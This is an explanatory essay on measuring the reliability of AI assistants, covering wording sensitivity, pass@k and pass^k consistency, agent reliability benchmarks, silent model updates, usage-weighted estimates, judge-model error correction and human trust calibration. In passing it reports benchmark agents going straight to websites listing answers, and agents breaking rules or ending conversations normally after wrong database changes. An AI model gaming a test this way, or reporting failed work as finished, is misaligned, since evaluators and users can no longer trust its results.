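Suppose two bookkeepers ask the same assistant about the same tax problems. It answers 90 percent of questions correctly when they include all the relevant facts and 50 percent when they don't. If the first bookkeeper includes the facts 80 percent of the time, the assistant's accuracy for them is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 82 percent. If the second includes them 30 percent of the time, it is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 62 percent. The assistant would therefore meet a 70 percent threshold for the first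 bookkeeper but not for the second.

The model still matters, because some models are less sensitive to wording than others. One wording may be enough to compare models on fixed questions, since Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original wording closely followed average accuracy across paraphrases. But the ranking can change when people use the models. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, Command R+ named relevant conditions least often of the models tested when given the full case, but mentioned them most often in conversations with users. Yet those users named the fewest relevant conditions in their final answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but they show why models also need to be tested with their users.

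Even the 94.9 percent that the models achieved "alone" depended on the researchers, who supplied every detail of a case written by doctors and the exact question to answer. The figure might apply to a doctor who enters complete notes, but it is far too high for a patient who asks only whether their headache could be due to stress.

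## Does an assistant that can do a task do it every time?

An assistant that completes a task once can fail it the next time, even if the user sends exactly the same words. Consistency is the extent to which repeated attempts at the same request have the same outcome. An average success rate doesn't measure consistency, because it depends only on how many attempts succeeded, not on which tasks they belonged to.

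### Two assistants with the same average

Suppose two assistants each have an average success rate of 50 percent on the same 100 tasks. The steady one always succeeds on 50 tasks and always fails on the other 50. The erratic one has an even chance of success on every attempt. Each assistant attempts each task five times.

| | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
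| Tasks with at least one success in five attempts | 50% | 97% |
| Tasks with five successes in five attempts | 50% | 3% |

The erratic assistant's chance of getting a task right five times in a row is 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. Its chance of failing all five times is the same, so it has about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Researchers call these two measures pass@k and pass^k. The first is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second is the share on which all k succeed. If p is the chance of success on a particular task, then

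pass@k = the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks

pass^k = the average of p^k over all tasks

With a single attempt, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. With five attempts and an average success rate of 50 percent, pass^5 could be anywhere from 3 to 50 percent, depending on how the failures are distributed across the tasks.

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate these measures by running each task several times. If 6 of 8 attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that two of those attempts picked at random both succeeded is 6/8 × 5/7, or 54 percent. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, says that such an estimate predicts future attempts only if attempts don't influence one another and the settings stay the same.

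The two measures can favour different models. In one part of *Bank-World*, three models attempted 25 tasks eight times each. Grok solved 20 tasks at least once but only one every time, while Opus solved 17 at least once and six every time. Detecting such a difference requires repeated runs, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that researchers often report only the average success rate from a single run.

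The bookkeeper from the earlier examples can divide the work sensibly only with the steady assistant. If it always matches invoices to payments correctly and always gets payroll wrong, the bookkeeper can hand over the invoices and keep the payroll. The erratic assistant is as likely to fail on one as on the other, and its success last week doesn't help predict whether it will succeed this week, so the bookkeeper would have to check everything it did.

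This advantage depends on the user being able to tell the two kinds of task apart. The erratic assistant may be more useful when checking is quick and failed attempts do no harm. A programmer with automatic tests could rerun it until the code passed, which would take two attempts on average. The steady assistant would fail on half of the programs however often the programmer tried.

### Twenty attempts at office work

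Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, found a similar contrast between real models. They tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. The model had to talk to a simulated customer or employee, follow the company's rules and change the right records in a database. An attempt succeeded only if the database ended up exactly as required, with no extra changes. (For 30 of the tasks, the final message also had to meet certain requirements.)

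Each model attempted each task 20 times. The table shows four of them.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks it always got right | Tasks it sometimes got right | Tasks it never got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

The average scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point, but Astra is much closer to the steady assistant and Kimi-K3 to the erratic one. A hotel that wanted a model to change bookings unsupervised could assign far more tasks to Astra than to Kimi-K3. If an employee reviewed every change before it took effect, Kimi-K3 might be the better choice, since it solved 476 tasks at least once and Astra only 360.

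That employee would have to check the records themselves, because most failures looked like successes. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts by 12 models. In 81 percent of these attempts, the model had changed something in the database and ended the conversation normally. In 67 percent, the last tool it used also returned no error message.

Some of the inconsistency may have come from the test setup rather than the models. The simulated customers were also language models, so their replies could vary between attempts, and Li and colleagues counted technical breakdowns as failures. But both models in the comparison were tested the same way, so the setup is unlikely to explain a gap of 231 tasks to 68.

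### Twelve measures instead of one

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tried to measure consistency together with several other qualities that an average leaves out. They started from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how a system fails and how much damage a failure does, and turned these concerns into twelve measures in four groups.

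| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four measures) | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and need similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness (three) | How far accuracy drops when tools break down, when data arrive in a different format, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability (three) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
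| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are |

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The later conference version covers 15, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It includes newer models such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra.

The models did tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's 165 questions require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service for a simulated airline. Each model ran each task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, altered data formats and deliberate faults in its tools.

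Rabanser and colleagues switched off the random variation in how a model chooses its words, except in models that reason at length, which did not offer this control and ran at their usual settings. Even with the variation off, results can differ between runs, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests they are handling, and one changed word early on can lead an agent to take different steps.

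The score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, a four–one split gives 0.36, and a three–two split gives 0.04. The steady assistant would score 1 on every task. The erratic assistant should score near zero, but with only five runs it would average 0.2, because the score can't distinguish a lucky or unlucky streak from consistency.

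The preprint made agents look more erratic than they were, because its formula gave a task zero unless every run had the same result. Models' scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30 to 75 percent before the correction. They range from 55 to 87 percent in the updated results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* website.

The main finding held after the correction. Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

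Agents' stated confidence came to match their success rates better, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But consistency improved little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, so they vary more from one run to the next.

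Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the scores work. Robustness makes up a third of overall reliability, and 12 of the 15 agents on the tracker already score above 0.9 for it, so that third has little room to rise. In *New Paper*, their article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that reliability can improve quickly even if accuracy improves faster. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. The three researchers doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

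### One score after all

Rabanser and colleagues warn against judging agents by a single success rate, but they publish a single reliability score, the plain average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. They leave safety out because serious harm is rare, and an average would hide it. They were also still revising their safety measures when they released the preprint.

Averaging can also hide ordinary weaknesses. Three agents on the tracker have the same overall score, 0.84, but their accuracies are 67, 71 and 79 percent, and their scores for consistent outcomes are 0.69, 0.71 and 0.81. A company choosing an agent to process refunds unattended would want to know about those differences.

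The overall score is also easy to mistake for a success rate. The tracker's lowest-scoring agent gets 0.69 but fails five tasks out of six. Repeated failure counts as consistent, and an agent that seldom succeeds can keep most of its low accuracy when someone rewords the instructions. Another agent with 28 percent accuracy has a higher overall score than one with 53 percent.

This is partly deliberate, since Rabanser and colleagues wanted to measure qualities that do not rise automatically with accuracy. They recommend reading the scores alongside accuracy. They don't claim to measure reliability as software engineers define it, because agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed operational profile.

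Rabanser and colleagues argue that the extra measures are still needed because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that the measures would become unnecessary if models improved to perfection, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They also accept that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas five times probably doesn't want the same list each time.

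A reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on preprints, strongly recommended the work but questioned giving the measures equal weight. A bank might care much more about broken rules than about varying costs, and the preprint gave little guidance on adjusting the score. The reviewer also asked whether some of the measures overlap, in which case the average would count the same strength twice. Two other criticisms were that agents rated their own confidence and that another language model judged how serious their violations were.

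The tests were also narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each task therefore accounts for almost 4 percent of a model's result. They tried only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set of tasks, and another might give different results.

Before the final version, they also fixed problems with GAIA. Some agents had gone straight to websites that listed the answers, and missing software had made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. Such failures would have made the agents look more consistent but would have been little evidence about the models.

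### When the assistant changes

These experiments all measure an assistant over a short period, but the provider may change it afterwards. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can happen while the assistant's name stays the same. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes how it is delivered. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Either can make an earlier test result out of date without any sign of this in the result itself.

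An assistant's behaviour can change a lot within months. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an experiment in which the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without any editing fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June 2023. A change in formatting could account for much of that drop, but a company that fed the programs directly into its own software would still have had a problem. More recently, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between two tests of ChatGPT-5, conducted two months apart under the same model name.

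In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that noticeably affects an assistant's behaviour without public disclosure. They examined what nine providers tell the public about their models. All nine offered names that identify a version, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently stood for. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one the provider had tested for safety. These results concern disclosure, so they can't show how often silent updates happen.

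A company that builds its own software on a model can often ask for a dated version, which protects it from an unannounced replacement. But a product can get worse even when the model stays the same, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how much the model reasons, because long waits had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
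- On March 26, it introduced a bug that made the assistant keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. One later test showed a 3 percent drop in performance with this instruction, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

A message in the program explained the first change, but most users kept the new default. None of the three changes affected developers who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface. A reliability figure measured through that interface in February could have remained accurate for those developers but been too high for people using Claude Code.

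Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and it did not reproduce the problems in its own tests. Individual users would find it even harder to detect a change, because an inconsistent assistant produces runs of bad results even when nothing has changed. An update might, for example, lower the assistant's success rate on the bookkeeper's requests from 90 to 85 percent. By a standard statistical calculation, the bookkeeper would need about 700 scored requests from before the update and 700 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. At 50 requests a week, that would take 14 weeks on each side of the update, whereas Anthropic reversed its change to the reasoning setting after five weeks.

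## How can reliability be worked out for a particular group of users?

One bookkeeper would need 14 weeks of requests each from before and after an update to notice a five-point drop in an assistant's success rate. A firm with fifty such bookkeepers would send as many requests in less than two working days, so it could detect the drop much sooner. People who do similar work also send a similar mix of requests, so a reliability figure makes more sense for a group like this than for everyone who uses the assistant.

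Zhao argues that a reliability figure should always describe a service as specified people use it under specified conditions. It should show how often those people can expect a particular kind of failure over a stated amount of use of one fixed version of the service, and how uncertain that estimate is. A ranking of models can't provide this information.

### Finding faults and estimating failures

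The argument comes from software engineering, where testing has two purposes. In debug testing, testers deliberately try difficult or suspicious inputs to find faults for programmers to remove. In acceptance testing, they treat the program as if it were already in use and check whether it fails rarely enough. Zhao compares this with learning to drive. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, whereas an examiner wants to see something like everyday driving. How often hill starts went wrong in lessons would be a poor estimate of how often the learner will stall on the way to work.

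Fault-finding tests can help estimate reliability if testers weight the results by how often each kind of question comes up in real use. Suppose half of the test questions are of an unusual kind that makes up only 2 percent of real use. The assistant fails on 30 percent of these and 1 percent of the ordinary questions, so its failure rate in the test is 15.5 percent. Weighted by real use, the rate is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.6 percent. Weighting can't correct for kinds of request that nobody tested.

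The same reasoning explains why the rarely triggered faults in Adams's IBM study hardly mattered to any one customer. They may matter more to a provider, because a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 years on each copy of a program would cause about 200 failures a year across a million copies running all the time. An attacker who discovered the trigger could also use it every day. Zhao accepts that attackers don't follow the usual mix of requests, and treats security as a separate question that needs its own tests.

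### Defining one use and one failure

The billing dispute mentioned earlier is part of Zhao's main example, an invented customer-support assistant. It can read a summary of the customer's account and the company's policies, answer questions about bills, and recommend passing a case to a person, but it can't change the account. One use is one conversation about a billing dispute, which ends when the customer gets an answer, the assistant passes the case on, the customer gives up, or the conversation reaches a set length.

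The company has to decide how to score each of these endings. Passing a case to a person might count as a success if the company wants a cautious assistant, but as a failure if it bought the assistant to save staff time.

It also has to decide how bad an error must be to count. In the example, errors that count include giving seriously wrong advice about a bill, revealing private account details, and telling a customer that a dispute is settled when it isn't, but not clumsy phrasing. Zhao wants definitions precise enough for independent assessors to divide up and score the conversations in the same way, but considers it an open question whether this is possible.

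### Weighting requests by how often they occur

The next step is to multiply the success rate on each kind of request by its share of the group's use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show how much those shares can matter. They gave four models two reading tests, an easier one with yes-or-no questions about short passages and a harder one with multiple-choice questions at high-school level.

GPT-4o got 90.9 percent of the easier test right and 55.2 percent of the harder one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, got 90.0 and 84.0 percent on the same tests. If 10 percent of a group's tasks resemble the harder test and the rest resemble the easier one, GPT-4o's overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.909 + 0.10 × 0.552, or 87.3 percent. The table shows the results for this mix and two others.

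| Harder test's share of use | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 89.4% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 84.6% |

Changing only the mix moves GPT-4o from well above the assumed 70 percent threshold to well below it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drops by less than 5 points because it did almost as well on the harder test as on the easier one.

The 51.7 percent is the harder test's share of all the questions in the two tests, and the researchers chose 10 and 90 percent for contrast, so none of these mixes reflects what real users ask.

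GPT-4o's score of 55.2 percent is also far below those of the other three models, which got between 82 and 86 percent on the same test, even though one of them, GPT-4o-mini, is a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. Elsewhere in the paper, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second of the four on this test, which can't be right if it scored 55.2 percent. GPT-4o's performance may therefore be less uneven than it appears in the table, although the arithmetic would hold for any assistant with those two success rates.

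The same group later used the two reading tests with a newer model, in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026). When the harder test's share of the mix rose from 10 to 90 percent, the reliability estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 90.3 to 89.1 percent. When an assistant performs almost equally well on both tests, a group of users would gain little from working out its exact mix of the two.

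A group that doesn't know its exact mix can use a range. If tasks like those in the harder test made up 40 to 60 percent of use, GPT-4o's success rate would be between 69 and 77 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's between 86 and 88 percent. The range for GPT-4o includes the 70 percent threshold, so a group that cared about that threshold would need better data on its use. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a rough idea of the mix would be enough.

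### Weighting the ways people ask

The success rate on each kind of request also depends on how people word it, as the experiments on rewording showed. Zhao proposes to describe wording in the same way as the mix of requests, with a list of the versions people use and how often they use each. In the notation from earlier, the success rate of user group u on task class i becomes

sᵤᵢ = Σ kᵤᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ

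where kᵤᵢⱼ is how often the group uses wording j for such a request, as a share of all its wordings, and sᵢⱼ is the assistant's success rate with that wording.

Suppose people ask an assistant whether they can deduct the cost of a laptop. The assistant is right 90 percent of the time when they use the correct tax terms, 80 percent when they use everyday words, and 60 percent when they paste in a rambling email that contains the same facts.

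| Group | Tax terms | Everyday words | Pasted email | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants | 80% | 15% | 5% | 87% |
| Shopkeepers | 10% | 40% | 50% | 71% |

A test that used only the correct tax terms would give 90 percent for both groups, which would be nearly right for the accountants but 19 points too high for the shopkeepers.

The hard part is finding out how often people use each wording. A computer can produce any number of paraphrases, but that doesn't show which ones people would write. The 76-point gap that Sclar and colleagues found between prompt layouts is limited as evidence about everyday use for the same reason, since the worst layout may be one that hardly anyone uses. Zhao suggests looking at how people have edited their past requests and at the different wordings that appear in usage records, or asking people to phrase a request themselves.

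If the shares remain uncertain, one can use the lowest plausible result. For example, if the shopkeepers use tax terms 10 percent of the time and paste in an email 30 to 60 percent of the time, the success rate would range from 75 down to 69 percent, and the cautious figure to claim would be 69 percent.

The calculation should count each difference between requests only once. For instance, a missing purchase date belongs in the mix of requests, and counting it again as a difference in wording would make the assistant look less reliable than it is.

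### Allowing for a judge that makes mistakes

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was right. For thousands of answers, the judge is often another language model, and its mistakes don't simply cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. If an assistant is right 90 percent of the time, this judge will mark 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.30, or 84 percent, of its answers as correct. If the assistant is right 50 percent of the time, the judge will mark 60 percent as correct. A real gap of 40 points between two assistants will therefore appear as 24 points.

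The correction for this comes from a 1978 formula:

true success rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of all answers the judge marks correct, q₁ is the share of right answers it marks correct, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it marks wrong. For the better assistant, the formula gives (0.84 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.90, which is its true rate.

Nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly, so people have to estimate them by marking a sample of the same answers, which adds uncertainty. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if people marked 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the corrected figure for the better assistant would still be uncertain by about 9 points either way, even if the judge had marked an unlimited number of answers. Better instructions or extra training for the judge can help, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites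 several earlier studies in which errors remained after both.

The problem is worse when failures are rare. Suppose 1.8 percent of billing conversations contain a serious failure, and a judge catches 80 percent of these but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the acceptable conversations. The judge will report a failure rate of 0.018 × 0.80 + 0.982 × 0.02, or 3.4 percent, and most of the conversations it flags will be acceptable.

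The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the sample as on the rest of the answers. A judge might be stricter in one language than in another, so a group of users may need its own sample. Zhao notes that checking that several judges agree is no substitute, because they could all share the same bias.

### From test results to a range

Some kinds of request will have plenty of test results and others very few. The hierarchical model of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore groups related kinds of request, such as two sorts of programming task, and uses evidence from the whole group to estimate the success rate for each kind. The estimate for a kind with thousands of results stays close to its own success rate, while the estimate for one with only ten results moves towards the rest of the group.

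*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to software that reads pages from the European Chemicals Agency and lists the hazard warnings for each substance. Two of the models tested, GPT-5-mini and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no mistakes in 20 attempts at pages with a single warning. On pages with several warnings, GPT-5-mini again made no mistakes, but Qwen got 30 of 70 attempts wrong. Because of Qwen's errors on those pages, the method allowed for a failure rate of up to 13.7 percent for Qwen on the single-warning pages, compared with 7.6 percent for GPT-5-mini.

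Using results from one kind of request to estimate reliability on another helps only if success on the first predicts success on the second. Assistants' uneven performance makes that doubtful, even for tasks that look alike. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the assessor to decide how to group requests.

Their model also allows for people having different expectations before any testing. Suppose an assistant gets 9 of 10 payroll questions right. A sceptic starts as if they had seen one success and three failures, and an optimist as if they had seen three successes and one failure. The sceptic's estimate is then 10/14, or 71 percent, and the optimist's is 12/14, or 86 percent. If the assistant had instead got 900 of 1,000 questions right, both estimates would round to 90 percent. The model calculates estimates from a range of such starting points and gives the lowest and highest.

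These refinements make the uncertainty clearer, but they don't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. In simulations with a true success rate of 58.6 percent, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared their hierarchical model with three others, including very simple ones. All of them came within 2 percentage points of the true rate, and the hierarchical model had no consistent advantage.

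The last step is to use the p^n formula from earlier to turn the success rate into the chance of completing a whole batch without a failure. For 100 requests, that chance is about 37 percent if the assistant is 99 percent reliable per request, and about 90 percent if it is 99.9 percent reliable. Someone running payroll for 100 employees will find the batch figure more useful if one error means redoing the whole run. The per-request success rate is more informative for users who can correct each mistake separately.

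### A billing assistant that fails its test

Zhao combines these steps in a claim about the billing assistant. The company will accept one particular version of the service only if the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent per conversation. A bound calculated this way will be at or above the true failure rate in at least 95 percent of such tests, provided the assumptions behind it hold.

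In the example, the estimated failure rate is 1.8 percent and the upper bound is 2.9 percent. The assistant fails the test because the upper bound is above 2.5 percent, although a company that looked only at the estimate would have accepted it. The result means that the company doesn't yet have enough evidence that the true rate is below 2.5 percent, but it doesn't prove that the rate is above it.

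All these numbers are invented. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would produce almost exactly the same result. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8 percent, but the upper bound would fall just below 2.5 percent, so the assistant would pass.

The limit is a business decision. A company that handles 10,000 disputes a month could meet a 2.5 percent limit and still have almost 250 serious failures a month.

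The claim also goes out of date, so Zhao wants the company to record the version of the service, the mix of requests and the scoring rules, and to say in advance which changes would require a new test. Under such a rule, each change Anthropic made to Claude Code in spring 2026 could have required a new assessment, but only if the company knew about the change. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests to keep costs down.

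### How well does the proposal hold up?

Zhao acknowledges that nobody has validated the whole procedure. The obvious test would be to predict a failure rate for a real group of users and compare it with the rate they experience. The published applications have not done this. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used invented mixes of test questions. Tunctürk and colleagues studied real software, but they simply assumed that 20 percent of its use would involve substances with a single hazard warning.

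Their way of sorting requests would also be hard to use, because nobody knows how many warnings a substance has until the software has read its page. They suggest sorting by something known in advance, such as the size of the molecule.

The mix of requests is hard to measure because assistant providers hold most of the usage records, and privacy limits what they can share. A company can log its own employees' requests, but small groups and unusual requests will produce little data. Complaints are a poor substitute because people report only some of the failures they notice. Zhao accepts that there will sometimes be too little data to support any claim.

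The mix of requests can also change in response to the assistant's reliability, because people stop asking for things it does badly and give it harder tasks when it does well. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it out of their calculations.

They also point out that a figure for a group, like a figure for everybody, can hide large differences between its members. The two bookkeepers in the earlier example had success rates of 82 and 62 percent with the same assistant and the same tax problems. A single figure for bookkeepers would be wrong for both, though probably less wrong than one that also covered novelists and programmers. Smaller groups would reduce this error but leave fewer results for estimating each figure.

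Long conversations cause a different problem, because failures in them may come in clusters. The simpler calculations assume that one result doesn't affect the next, which is reasonable if every request starts a new conversation. Suppose half of an assistant's conversations go well, with 99 percent of answers right, and half go badly, with 89 percent right. The average is 94 percent, which would give a 29 percent chance of twenty right answers in a row under the simpler calculations. The real chance is 46 percent, because nearly all the perfect runs come from the good conversations. In a bad conversation, the chance is 10 percent.

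Clusters also make test results less informative, because twenty answers from one bad conversation provide less evidence than twenty independent answers. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues tried to measure this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of test questions without clearing the conversation. They fitted a statistical model in which a conversation can pass through good and bad spells. For Claude's reading questions, they found spells with success rates of about 95, 66 and 16 percent, each of which tended to last for many questions. Allowing for these spells made the 95 percent range for Claude's reliability 22 percentage points wide, much wider than when they treated every answer as independent.

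However, the evidence that these spells are real is weak. A model with three kinds of spell predicted Claude's later answers hardly any better than a model with none. When the researchers shuffled the answers at random, which should have removed any effect of order, the range was still 23 points wide. In simulated data with no clusters, the model with spells gave a range more than five times as wide as the independent calculation. Much of the extra width may therefore come from the more complicated model rather than from the conversations themselves. The conversations were also artificial, since few people ask hundreds of unrelated reading questions in a row.

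Tunctürk and colleagues tested each model on only nine substances, submitting each substance ten times. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in its 90 attempts. When they treated every attempt as separate evidence, they estimated its failure rate at between 0.05 and 3.6 percent. When they counted each substance only once, the range was 0.4 to 33.5 percent.

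## Can people learn where an assistant is reliable, and do published figures help?

A reliability figure for a group of users helps them only if it leads them to use the assistant better. A bookkeeper who learns that the assistant gets 67 percent of bookkeepers' requests right still has to decide whether to believe a particular answer. To do that, they need some idea, from experience or from someone else, of which answers are likely to be wrong.

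### Trusting the average and trusting the parts

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They use three terms to describe how well a person's trust matches what a machine can do.

Trust is poorly calibrated when people trust a system too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted their navigation system too much. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little and refused to use them.

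A person's trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when a machine's ability varies widely. It has high functional specificity if the person trusts each of the machine's functions according to how well that function works, and high temporal specificity if their trust adjusts as the machine gets better or worse from moment to moment.

Suppose an assistant succeeds on 95 percent of rewriting requests and 60 percent of tax questions, and three people each send it equal numbers of both. Its reliability for each person is 77.5 percent, which is also the average success rate each of them expects.

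| | Expected success on rewriting | Expected success on tax |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 75% |
| Chloe | 95% | 60% |

If Ana, Ben and Chloe each send 100 requests of each kind, the assistant will get 5 of each person's rewritten texts and 40 of their tax answers wrong. Suppose each has time to check 100 answers and can spot any error in them. Ana has no reason to prefer one kind, so she checks at random and catches about 22 of the 45 errors. Ben and Chloe check the tax answers and catch 40. But if Ben can get 70 percent of tax questions right by himself, his poor resolution will lead him to think the assistant is better at them than he is, when it is worse.

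Ana would learn nothing from a published figure of 77.5 percent. The figure could usefully correct the expectations of someone who assumed 95 percent, or 50 percent, on everything. But it is the same for every request, so it can improve the calibration of people's trust without improving its resolution or specificity.

### When one part fails

People can fail to adjust their trust in a tool to the situation, even when its reliability varies predictably. In an experiment reported in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003), air traffic controllers looked for conflicts with a tool that was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. A controller who knew this could accept the tool's advice in normal traffic and check it more carefully when those aircraft left their plans. Masalonis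 proposed that training might help controllers who did not adjust their trust in this way.

People also seem to judge separate aids together. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges while steering a simulated unmanned aircraft. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. The results suggested that people combined their experience of the two aids into one overall impression of reliability, which Keller and Rice call system-wide trust, rather than judging each aid separately, which they call component-specific trust.

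That impression could be right on average but wrong about each aid. If one aid were always right and the other were right 70 percent of the time, a person who thought each was 85 percent reliable would check the first unnecessarily and the second too little.

*Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust* found a similar reaction among airline passengers. The experiment compared a flight on which the oxygen masks worked with one on which they failed. After the failure, passengers also trusted the aircraft's other automated devices less, although the devices worked independently of one another. In most cases, trust in these other devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks.

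This spread of distrust may be reasonable. Two devices on a plane can work independently but share a maintenance crew, so a passenger who sees an oxygen mask fail has some reason to wonder what else the airline has neglected. An assistant's skills are more closely linked, because the same model usually rewrites the emails and gives the tax advice. A bad answer about tax is therefore some evidence about the rest of its work, but how much depends on what caused the error. If the model's knowledge of tax law is out of date, its emails may still be good.

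How people's trust works with consumer products is less clear. Lopez et al. (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, called it unresolved whether a driver whose adaptive cruise control fails loses trust in that feature alone or also in the car's other automated features. Drivers can at least name the features separately, whereas an assistant usually does everything through one text box under one name, so its users have fewer cues for telling its skills apart. That might encourage system-wide trust, though none of these experiments tested an assistant.

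### Learning the pattern of errors

Someone who uses an aid for long enough may work out when it fails. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a computer game to study how people do this. Players had to decide whether objects on an assembly line were defective, but they could not tell from the objects' appearance because the researchers had generated the rule for defects at random. For each object, a player could accept the recommendation of an AI called Marvin or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing.

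If p is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting pays on average when

4p > 16(1 − p), or p > 0.8.

Suppose Marvin is wrong about all small circles, which make up 20 percent of the objects, and right about everything else. Over 100 objects, a player who always accepts earns 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents. A player who presses the button for small circles and otherwise accepts earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. Knowing only that Marvin is 80 percent reliable would not help a player choose between accepting and pressing the button, since at that rate both pay the same on average.

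Bansal and colleagues recruited 25 online workers for each version of the game. Players generally got closer to the best possible score with practice. One player, whose Marvin failed on small circles, first learned to distrust small red ones and then lost money on small blue ones. This player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, then realised that colour didn't matter.

Players did worse when Marvin's errors followed a two-part rule (e.g. "red squares and small circles") than a one-part rule (e.g. "red squares"). Scores also tended to be lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave players more possible rules to consider.

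Randomness made an even bigger difference. In two versions, Marvin failed on only one kind of object, 85 percent of the time in one version and 70 percent in the other. Players still learned the pattern, and the share making the best choice rose towards 100 percent. In another version, Marvin failed on 85 percent of one kind of object and 15 percent of all the others, and the share making the best choice stayed close to 50 percent.

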